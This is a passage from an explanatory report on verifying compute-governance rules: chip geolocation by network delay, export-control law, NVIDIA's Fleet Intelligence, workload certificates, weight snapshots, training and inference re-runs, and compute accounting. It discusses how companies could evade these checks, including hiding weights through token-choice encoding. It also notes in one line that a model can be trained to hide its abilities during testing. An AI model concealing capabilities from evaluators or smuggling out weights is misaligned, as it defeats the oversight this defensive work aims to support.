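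Signing also takes time, and each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the safe limit. If a GPU took 100 milliseconds to sign, it would add 15,000 kilometres, and no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is sure the chip can't sign any faster. Alternatively, the chip and the landmark can agree on a secret beforehand, and the chip can then answer the timed challenge with a very short calculation that uses the secret. The GPU's firmware would have to support this and keep the secret from the CPU.

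A landmark close to the declared site is enough to show that a chip is not in a distant forbidden country. Brass and Aarne call this the anti-smuggling problem and think a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip without knowing where to look is harder and takes several landmarks. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. Brass and Aarne estimate that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

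These systems usually estimate distance from ordinary internet traffic instead of the speed of light, which would give circles too large to be useful. In the scheme the outline favours, landmarks first measure delays to one another, then fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay. About 95 per cent of the measurements fall under this curve. Each landmark then pings the chip around 20 times and uses the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay caused by temporary congestion.

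This makes it possible to cheat again. Suppose that in normal traffic a reply after 10 milliseconds nearly always comes from within 600 kilometres. A company with its own fibre line could answer from 950 kilometres away in 9.5 milliseconds and appear to be within 600. Brass and Aarne raise this problem with dark fibre, meaning private or unused lines that avoid the usual congestion and detours. The light-speed limit would still hold, but it allows a much larger circle of possible locations.

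The curve can also give the wrong location for an honest owner's chips. If it failed for one chip in 20, it would misplace 5,000 of the company's 100,000. Repeating the measurement helps when a busy network caused the error, but not when every chip in a hall shares the same unusual route. The outline suggests consulting internet providers before opening an investigation.

Verifying a chip's location from network delay is harder near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so to rule out the opposite shore from a landmark beside the chip, the whole exchange would have to take less than 0.9 milliseconds. Delay measurements over the internet are unlikely to distinguish between two halls on the same site, and locating a chip that precisely still requires a visit.

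Location checks needn't be very frequent. An owner can restart a GPU with different firmware in minutes, but can't ship a hall full of servers abroad, install them and bring them back between two daily checks.

#### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system for catching smugglers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or under $10 per chip for a fleet of 100,000. They do not specify where the landmarks should go. The outline cites research that located computers in Europe to within 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and research in the United States that needed 450 for similar precision. A verifier can rent landmark servers from cloud companies, though a rival state would want to choose the companies itself.

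The method seems close to practical use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration on H100s. Brass and Aarne expect that a delay-based system combined with a registry would deter most non-state adversaries. A state could afford private fibre and a laboratory, so delay checks between rival states can support inspections but can't replace them.

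### What American law is about to require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported plans for such a bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose audits instead of pings, so the law might never lead to delay-based location checks. The bill would also make manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

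The bill now awaits passage as part of the annual defence package, which Congress has approved every year for half a century. According to Eastland, this version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If it becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the one-year deadline, companies might not have to comply until December 2027.

The industry has objected that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could of course do it. Newsroom America noted that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, but NVIDIA's later actions support his account.

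Location rules leave a large gap because a Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving them. The House passed a bill against such remote access in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reported that it had stalled in the Senate. The Commerce Department then acted on its own, and since November it has required sellers to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A vice president at an American reseller with a Malaysian hub told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

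Licences can also carry conditions. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate and would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee could report a front company or an unlisted building that no signal from a chip would reveal.

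### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that could serve as an inventory. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Star, December 2025) reported an NVIDIA official's description of a program that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. At the time, NVIDIA presented the program as an optional service that would let customers monitor power use, temperature and faults. It released the finished version, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States would have to use it.

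The customer installs an open-source program on each server. The program collects data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA says the program can only read data and cannot change the server's settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the program also collects a signed attestation each day or on demand. The service accepts Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not attest them.

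It is less clear how the product establishes location. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. The operator assigns each machine to a zone, so a smuggler could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Singapore. The guide doesn't mention delay measurement. NVIDIA may use it in its audits, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) said that the company had given neither the exact method nor a starting date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported no stated penalty for customers who refuse.

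Until NVIDIA publishes the method, Fleet Intelligence is best treated as an inventory backed by attestation on newer chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company also plans to send people to customers' sites after delivery, and those visits may be the stronger check.

China objects to such tracking. After American politicians called for location checks on chips, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether the company's chips contained backdoors. According to The Star, NVIDIA replied that its GPUs have no kill switch and that its servers cannot send commands to them. The company had also resisted proposals for built-in trackers, saying it did not install "secret tracking devices" in its products.

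Outsiders can check the open-source program on the server but not the GPU's closed firmware. China's concern is plausible, since Brass and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking", which would slow or disable a chip whose location the regulator could not verify. Even if a treaty forbade such locks, China would have to trust firmware that it cannot read.

### Chips outside any registry

A new registry would start with a large backlog of unrecorded chips. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while the two Gulf approvals alone allowed 70,000.

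NVIDIA could help to measure the backlog, because it has issued a certificate for each GPU with a device key. The government could ask owners to register their chips by a certain date, and then calculate

unaccounted for = chips made − chips registered − chips proved destroyed

The result would not reveal where the missing chips were. It would include discarded chips and chips whose honest owners never replied, so it would be an upper limit on the number of hidden chips from that maker. Every other maker would have to supply its own count.

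Criminal cases give a rough lower limit on the number of smuggled chips. The American cases that The Star mentioned in December 2025 involved more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is about 5,300 GPUs, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 54 days. Senator Mike Rounds's office has since cited reports of at least eight networks with transactions above $100 million each, which at the same price is some 27,000 chips in total. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth. These figures overlap, some are allegations, and the price of a server includes more than its GPUs. Still, the number of smuggled chips is probably well into the thousands.

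Owners of unregistered chips might not even need to put them all in one place to train a model. Training normally requires the chips to combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that means exchanging about 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit line and is too slow to do at every step. But developers can let each site train alone for several hundred steps before combining the results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the average delay falls to about a third of a second per step, though this may reduce the model's quality.

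Suppose a company spreads 5,000 unregistered chips over five buildings, which slows the chips by 30 per cent. The company would reach the EU's threshold in 83 days instead of 58. Each building would hold only 1,000 chips, so it would be easier to pass off as an ordinary data centre.

Shavit concludes that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that a verifier can reliably detect. For example, 20,000 chips missing from the registry could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if their holder ran them together for 90 days at the speed assumed earlier. A government could not then rely on the registry to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and would have to find more of the missing chips or look for the buildings that house them.

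## Signed records of the work a chip has done

A GPU's signed report identifies the chip's firmware but not the job it ran. To prove what its chips did, the company needs workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, data and model involved in a computation. Researchers have built and tested several parts of such a system, mostly on small models, but no published design is yet secure against an owner determined to cheat.

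### What a certificate would contain

For a training job, a useful certificate would contain at least these items:

- a hash of the program and its settings, including the random seeds
- a hash of the training data, in the order the program used it
- hashes of the model's weights at the start and at the end
- the identity numbers of the chips that took part, with starting and finishing times
- a signature from a key that the government can trace to a trusted certificate

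For inference, the certificate would instead cover the model's weights, the user's request and the answer. If those weights have the same hash as the weights at the end of a declared training run, the government knows which run produced the model.

A program under the company's control could sign any hashes the company liked, so the certificate has to come from system software that the company cannot alter, such as the GPU's firmware and the CPU's hypervisor (the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart). Baker and colleagues think a hypervisor could be made secure enough, because some open-source ones have only tens of thousands of lines of code. The Linux operating system has millions, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. To keep an altered CPU from giving a GPU unrecorded work, each chip could work only with chips that provide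 a certificate for their own software.

### Random snapshots of a model's weights

In 2023, Shavit proposed a simpler record that covers only the model's weights at occasional moments. A large model does not fit into one GPU's memory, so each GPU holds a part of the weights, called a shard. Training changes the shard at every step. The shard's millions of numbers depend on all the data and settings used so far, so a different training run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

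1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the GPU and briefly freezes it. If the company knew the moment in advance, it could swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the shard ω to the server's CPU, which saves it in the company's own storage.
3. The firmware computes the hash h = H(ω). It either writes h into memory on the chip that only the firmware can change, or signs h and sends it to a server the government trusts. In the second case, the GPU stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
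4. Months later, the government picks a hash and asks for the shard behind it. The company must supply an ω that matches h, together with a training transcript that explains it. The transcript consists of the data in order, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights that developers save during training anyway.

Inspectors need to examine only some of the chips, because a single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If they examine s chips chosen at random, their chance of finding such a snapshot is

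P = 1 − (1 − u(1 − e^(−fT)))ˢ

where u is the share of the company's chips that took part, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The term e^(−fT) is the chance that a participating chip took no snapshot at all. At an H100's full rated speed, 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would occupy about 3,900 of the company's 100,000 chips. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips would hold at least one, and inspecting 62 chips a month would catch the run nine times in ten.

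Shavit's own calculation gives 771 inspections a year for a run of about this size. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would require about 24,300 inspections a year, because a developer could hide it on far fewer chips. These figures apply to runs that reach twice the legal limit, since snapshots taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation.

Freezing one GPU can hold up all the others that work in step with it. If 5,000 GPUs each took a snapshot every ten days, the run would stop about 500 times a day. Assuming each stop lasted two seconds, the run would lose 17 minutes a day, or 1.2 per cent of its time. A run on all 100,000 chips would lose more than five hours a day, so the largest clusters would need to take snapshots less often. Less frequent snapshots could be enough for these clusters, since inspectors would have more participating chips to find.

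The firmware for this does not exist. NVIDIA would have to write it, refuse to sign any other new versions, and block the older versions it has already signed. Owners also use these GPUs for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew no straightforward way for firmware to recognise a training job. He therefore expected governments to exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would not cover those chips.

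### Declarations, and weights in disguise

Baker and colleagues' workload certificates would cover more than the weights, because the company would declare each job before running it.

1. The company loads the job and declares whether it is training or inference. It also lists which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' requests.
2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and against the data it sees while the job runs.
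3. It checks whether the model meets the agreed rules, for example by running a safety test on it.
4. It signs the result.

The software could sign a log for the government to examine later, or run the government's secret tests inside a trusted execution environment and release only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version from 2023. EQTY Lab's commercial product also signs records of code and data, but its customers generally want those records to be accurate.

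Baker and colleagues list the second step among the unsolved problems. The company could declare a weather model and point to the memory that holds its weights, but hide a second model in memory labelled as weather data, scrambled so that only the company's program can read it. Monitoring what enters and leaves the cluster would not rule this out, because the program could generate training data inside the cluster and send out the finished weights disguised as a forecast.

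How the data moves offers some clues. During training, the GPUs repeatedly add up their corrections to the weights and share the total, and at the end the weights are normally the cluster's main output. The software could also test whether supposed text has the usual word frequencies, or ask the company to show where a sample of its data came from. A program written to defeat these tests might still pass them. Shavit's snapshots have a similar problem, since the firmware has to identify which part of memory to hash. He suggests saving the program alongside the snapshot so that inspectors can work out later where it stored the weights.

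### Re-running part of a training run

Snapshots and certificates both give the government a claimed training history, and it must test whether that history could have produced the weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The practical alternative is to repeat a small part of the run.

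*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea to settle disputes over stolen models. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the order of the data. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one with the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent a training history, and Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards through the training takes at least as much computation as training forwards.

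Other researchers soon forged histories that passed the original checks. A government also faces a stronger opponent than a model's owner does. The company being checked trained the model itself, so it can alter the true history, and it may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide what it did. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) adapts the method so that blockchain participants train models instead of solving puzzles, but its guarantees assume a rational attacker who responds to the scheme's incentives, which would matter little to a state hiding a military project.

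Choi and colleagues set out to prove which data went into a model, a task they call proof-of-training-data. They add several checks to the original method:

- The company must generate the initial weights from a short random seed with a known program, so it cannot start close to the answer it wants.
- The company must fix the data and a random order for it in advance, so it cannot arrange the data to steer the weights towards a chosen result.
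- The verifier tests every segment between two checkpoints for signs that the model has just seen the stated data. This catches invented checkpoints that a few re-runs would probably miss.
- The verifier also checks that the model forgets old data gradually. A sudden loss of memory suggests that the company has joined pieces of two different runs.

The memory test relies on a model predicting text slightly better just after training on it. Prediction error is called loss, and for a piece of training text d the test computes

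M(d) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Suppose M is 0.01 at the checkpoint before a segment and 0.08 at the checkpoint after it. The increase of 0.07 suggests that the model trained on d during that segment.

The verifier can also use these jumps to limit how much data the company could have skipped. The verifier finds the value that 10 per cent of unseen texts fall below. If the company used all the stated data, very few texts in the segment should fall below that value. If 2 per cent do, the company skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 per cent, of the segment.

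Choi and colleagues observed this effect in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model. Their checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues do not prove that the checks are secure, and a suspicious segment still has to be re-run.

Fixing the data in advance does not work for some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training. This is a serious gap, because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training.

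A company could also get around the checks with a dishonest program. Its "training" code might just copy finished weights hidden in the data. A re-run would match, because the verifier's computer would copy the same weights. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to confirm that the code has the recognisable structure of a training program. Shavit adds that a government can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a company that cheats has to commit to a false history without knowing which tests it will face.

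### From one training step to a later challenge

Suppose the company trains a model on 5,000 of its chips, taking 200,000 steps and about 10²⁵ operations. Before it starts, it publishes a commitment to its code, data and settings on a ledger. The government then supplies a random number, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

Each training step changes every weight according to

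new weight = old weight − η × g

where g, the gradient, shows how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2.000, g is 0.5 and η is 0.001, the new weight is 1.9995. The company saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

At step 71,430 of a training run, the firmware on one GPU takes a snapshot of its shard of the model. It hashes the shard, signs the hash together with the time and the chip's number, and sends the signed record to the ledger. So far, nobody outside the company has seen any of the weights or data.

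Six months later, the government challenges this entry. The company produces the shard, whose hash matches, and opens the commitment to its code and data. The government loads the checkpoint from step 71,000 on a small cluster that both sides trust and runs the next 430 steps.

The result will not match the shard exactly, because tiny rounding differences between runs build up during training. The government therefore measures how far apart the two results are, compared with how far the weights moved:

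error = |re-run − reported| ÷ average distance moved

For example, a single weight might be 2.000 in the checkpoint and 1.950 in the shard. If the re-run gives 1.951, the error is 0.001 ÷ 0.0495, or 2 per cent. If the company had lied about its data, the re-run might give 2.030, an error of 0.080 ÷ 0.040, or 200 per cent. A real test does the same calculation with the whole shard, and the government has to choose a limit that the error rarely exceeds when a company has been honest.

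The hash commits the company to one exact shard, because any change to the shard would change the hash. The re-run is a rough test of whether the stated training produces that shard. Even this short test of 430 steps takes about 2 × 10²² operations, which would keep 100 H100s busy for six days at the speed assumed earlier.

### Checking a finished model's answers

Inference is easier to check than training because producing one answer takes far less computation. To recompute an answer, the government needs the weights, the request, the settings and the random seed. Zero-knowledge proofs could make the re-run unnecessary, but they are still far too slow for large models.

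An honest re-run may still give a different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the GPU model, its software and how many requests it handles at once. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, an auditor who repeats a correct computation on a different GPU may therefore not get a bit-for-bit match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same request, although it always picked the word it rated most probable.

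#### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues measure whether the differences are small enough to be rounding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token a score ℓ. The program then adds a random number g, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If both sides use the same seed, they add the same random numbers. For each token, the verifier computes

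δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T g꜀)

where v is the token the verifier would have picked and c is the one the company reported. When they agree, δ is zero. A δ of 0.01 could easily be rounding, but a δ of 5 could not. One token is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages over many.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest runs. To imitate a provider that cuts costs, they also ran the models with weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16. About 300 tokens were enough to tell these runs from honest ones almost perfectly. The method adds no computation for the provider, and the verifier can check a finished text three to five times as fast as a model can write one.

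Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the team mixed results from different GPU models, the basic test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the 30-billion-parameter model. It could when both sides used the same GPU type and software.

A more sensitive version compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. The provider compresses these values into a short fingerprint while generating the text, and two tokens can be enough to detect 4-bit weights. But a provider could also produce a valid fingerprint by writing any text and running the right model over it afterwards, so the fingerprint proves only that the model processed the text. *TAO* (2025) also accepts small differences, but sets a separate error limit for each mathematical operation inside the model.

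Any tolerance leaves some room to cheat. Where two tokens have almost equal totals, the company could choose between them to encode a hidden message, and over many answers it could smuggle out a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, checks like these limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with one false alarm in 10,000. Smuggling out a very large model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

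#### Reproducing every bit

The verifier doesn't need this tolerance if it can reproduce the rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs on NVIDIA GPUs gave identical results when they used the same GPU model, weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs, and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). Two cards of the same model from different cloud companies also gave identical results. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

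The first four conditions rarely change while a model is in service, so the company would mainly have to record one extra number, the batch size, at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary CPU. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it exactly reproduced all 71 million values compared in one attention block, a main component of the model. A government could therefore check an H100's work without owning one. The company could store a hash of one set of numbers from the model's last layer instead of all those values, because the hash depends on nearly everything computed before it.

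Exact matching can also reveal hidden requests through changes in rounding. If the company secretly added a 65th request to a declared batch of 64, the rounding in the other 64 answers would often change, but not always. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size had no effect when the GPU was reading in texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software designed to give the same result for any batch size. A government that wanted to detect hidden requests this way would have to forbid such software.

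The government needs to check only a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the government would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that falsified one record in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that these checks would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a large model, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind one day's traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. A few server CPUs could do the checks in a day.

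That estimate takes the 3,200 answers from only 50 batches of 64. If the company falsified whole batches instead of scattered answers, the government would have a 5 per cent chance of finding a falsified batch among those 50. It should draw its answers from 3,200 different batches, which could take up to 64 times as much computation if it had to re-run each batch in full. Even then, it would be re-running less than a thousandth of the day's traffic.

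Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary, because real services mix GPU types and software. Alves and colleagues instead designed EigenAI to require exact matches, because a difference of even one bit would leave it unclear whether the operator had cheated. The choice probably depends on what the verifier can demand. A customer who sees only a model's answers needs the statistical test. A government that can make the company record its hardware, software and batch sizes should insist on exact matches, at least for inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Cankaya did not test training, which uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

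### Counting operations and recognising training

Some rules can be checked without a full history. For example, a limit of 10²⁵ operations depends only on how much computation went into a model, and chip-hours give a rough ceiling on that amount. Running 5,000 H100s for 58 days takes about 7 million chip-hours, enough for at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the chip's full rated speed. At the more realistic speed assumed earlier, the total is about 10²⁵.

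The H100's performance counters could replace this estimate with a measurement. According to Ansari, they track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them for finding faults and improving performance, and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. They may be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies.

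Stronger designs would build the counting into new hardware, such as the security blocks that Petrie designed for licensing chips. Ansari estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. A separate guarantee processor could instead monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature.

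An accurate count still would not show what the operations were for. The company could have used them to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer customers' questions. It could also pad a program with useless arithmetic to make a small job look like a large one.

Power use and network traffic partly indicate the type of work a chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers were separating training from other kinds of computing, which is easier than separating it from inference, and nobody was trying to fool them. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary jobs, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

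Snapshots could help distinguish training from inference, because only training changes a model's weights. If a GPU's shard has the same hash on Monday and Friday, the GPU was probably serving a finished model. The company could evade this check by leaving the main weights alone and training a small add-on elsewhere in memory. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, since much of the computation is a model generating answers that the company later trains on. A government that exempted inference from its rules would have to decide how to count this work.

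### Which claims are hardest to prove

The table orders five claims from the easiest to the hardest to prove against a company that wants to cheat.

| Claim | Evidence | Demonstrated so far | How a cheat could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours used | Usage and billing records | Routine at cloud companies | Leave some chips out of the records |
| Number of operations | Counters on the chip | Counters exist on the H100, but no tamper-resistant version does | Alter the readings, or pad programs with useless work |
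| Training or inference | Power and network patterns, changes in the weights | 95 per cent accuracy for training against other computing, with cooperative users | Imitate the pattern of a permitted job |
| Use of a named model | Re-running a sample of answers | Statistical tests up to 30 billion parameters, exact imitation on a CPU for 4 billion | Answer unrecorded requests with another model |
| No prohibited training data | Training transcript, memory tests, partial re-runs | Memory tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters | Add a few documents, or disguise them |

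The order would change for some purposes. If the government already has a recorded request and answer, testing which model produced the answer is more reliable than classifying a job from its power use. Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that the company used it, because the evidence has to cover months of training.

Prohibited data is the hardest to detect because a small amount may be enough to matter. If the company slipped forbidden texts into one of the 200 segments in the earlier example, re-running five segments would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of including that one. Even if it were included, a few texts among millions might change the weights by less than the normal rounding differences. Choi and colleagues accept that any practical check is nearly certain to miss changes to only a few pieces of data. The company could also disguise the texts within the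 declared data, for instance by encoding biological sequences so that a search would not recognise them.

A government worried about a specific danger, such as help with building weapons, may therefore learn more by testing the finished model for that ability. A certificate would still be useful, because the hash of the tested weights can show that the company later deployed the same model. But the test can fail, because a developer can train a model to hide its abilities.

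## Showing that no record is missing

A company can hide a training run without forging anything, by withholding the run's certificates. Suppose its chips sign 500 workload certificates in a month and it publishes 480. Every published signature is valid, every hash matches, and the ledger proves that nobody has changed an entry since. If the government re-runs a random sample of the published jobs, it will get the right result every time, because the sample cannot include the 20 jobs the company left out.

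Published records sometimes reveal that another record is missing. Baker and colleagues would require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. If an inference certificate lists weights whose training no certificate records, a training record is missing. But a company that trained a model in secret can avoid detection by also withholding the records of the model's use.

In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. An inspector can check correctness one record at a time, but completeness concerns everything the company did. To test completeness, the government needs a total that the company doesn't control, such as the number of certificates a chip has signed or the number of hours in a month. Even then, the test covers only chips in the registry.

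### Counters, powered memory and lapsing licences

Baker and colleagues list four remedies that a government could combine: a counter that nobody can turn back, memory that never loses power, licences that lapse unless records arrive, and compute accounting, which compares the recorded work with the time the chips had available.

The chip's system software keeps a counter, adds one to it whenever a job starts, and writes the new number into the job's certificate. If the company publishes certificates 1 to 411 and 413 to 500, number 412 is missing. The company could also hold back the latest certificates, 501 to 520, without leaving a gap. To detect this, the government has the chip sign its current count, 520, together with a fresh nonce. The nonce prevents the company from reusing an older reply that gives the count as 500.

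The software has to count jobs when they start. If it counted only finished certificates, the company could train for 29 days and cut the power just before the chip signed the certificate. The count must also survive a power cut and never go down. Baker and colleagues suggest storing it in fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, or in other memory whose value can only increase. The counter also needs enough bits to avoid running out. At one certificate an hour, a 16-bit counter would return to zero after about seven and a half years.

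When a chip breaks, its job count may be lost. If each chip included its count in an hourly signed report, a breakdown could hide only the jobs that started after the last report.

A chip without such a counter could keep its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The government then has to know that the power stayed on. When the chip starts, the government sends it an encrypted random password, which the system software keeps in memory. If the chip can still return the password a month later, it has not restarted, and its list of certificates should be intact. This assumes that the company can't copy the password out of memory and put it back after a restart. Servers also restart for repairs and updates, and the method works badly if this happens often. At one restart per chip per month, the company would have to explain 100,000 restarts.

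Expiring licences can also make a company report its work. Each chip sends its certificates to the government, which returns a signed receipt, and the chip slows down if no receipt arrives within the agreed time. At the speed assumed earlier, the company's 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold in about three days, so weekly receipts would come too late to stop such a run. The government would still notice that the chips had stopped reporting. A receipt shows only that the government received what the chip sent. The software must therefore send every certificate, and a counter would help to confirm that it did.

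A foreign government could slow an honest owner's chips by refusing receipts. Baker and colleagues describe a version that would keep the government informed without letting it block licence renewals. Only a few of the owner's chips could approve renewals, and the government would monitor all communication with them. If someone sabotaged those few chips, the whole fleet would lose its licences, so the owner would need spares in secure storage.

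Counters, powered memory and licences all fail if the chip can run without the software that keeps the records. An owner who ran a GPU with other firmware for a weekend would produce no certificates, and the counter would not increase. Hardware often lets its owner switch off secure boot. Some vendors have tried to remove that option through updates, but the updates had flaws that attackers could exploit. Baker and colleagues suggest a second hardware counter that counts the clock cycles the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector could then see whether unrecorded work was possible and for how long. NVIDIA's attestation results have no field for either counter, so a government could not use these counters with today's reports.

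### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim of compute accounting as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In 30 days, the company's 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours available. Each certificate states how many of them its job used. If the certificates add up to 95 per cent of the total, 3.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. The most work that the company could have hidden in them is

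hidden operations = unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × rated speed × utilisation

where rated speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the share of it that a job achieves. The H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full utilisation the result is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At a more realistic 40 per cent, it is about 5 × 10²⁴, or half the threshold.

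That lower figure is not very reassuring, because the company could continue the run the next month. Two months with the same gap would allow 10²⁵ operations even at 40 per cent utilisation. The government therefore has to add up unexplained hours over the longest time a run might take, rather than restart the count each month.

To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations within a single month at full utilisation, a company with 100,000 H100s would need certificates covering more than 96 per cent of its chip-hours. With the same number of NVIDIA B200s, rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the certificates would have to cover more than 98 per cent. With a million H100s, they would have to cover 99.6 per cent, because the threshold stays the same while each percentage point represents ten times as many chip-hours.

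#### Hiding work in declared hours

The company can also hide work by understating utilisation, even if its certificates account for every hour. Suppose it claims that its jobs ran at 30 per cent utilisation when they ran at 40. The declared work then needed only 54 million chip-hours, which left the other 18 million free for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations.

To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the government first verify the declared operations, then calculate how long they should have taken:

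hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The government has to assume a high utilisation, because a company that exceeds the assumed figure can hide some of its hours. But a high assumption penalises honest companies that fall short of it. If the government assumes 50 per cent and the company achieves 40, a fifth of its hours, or 14.4 million, will look unexplained.

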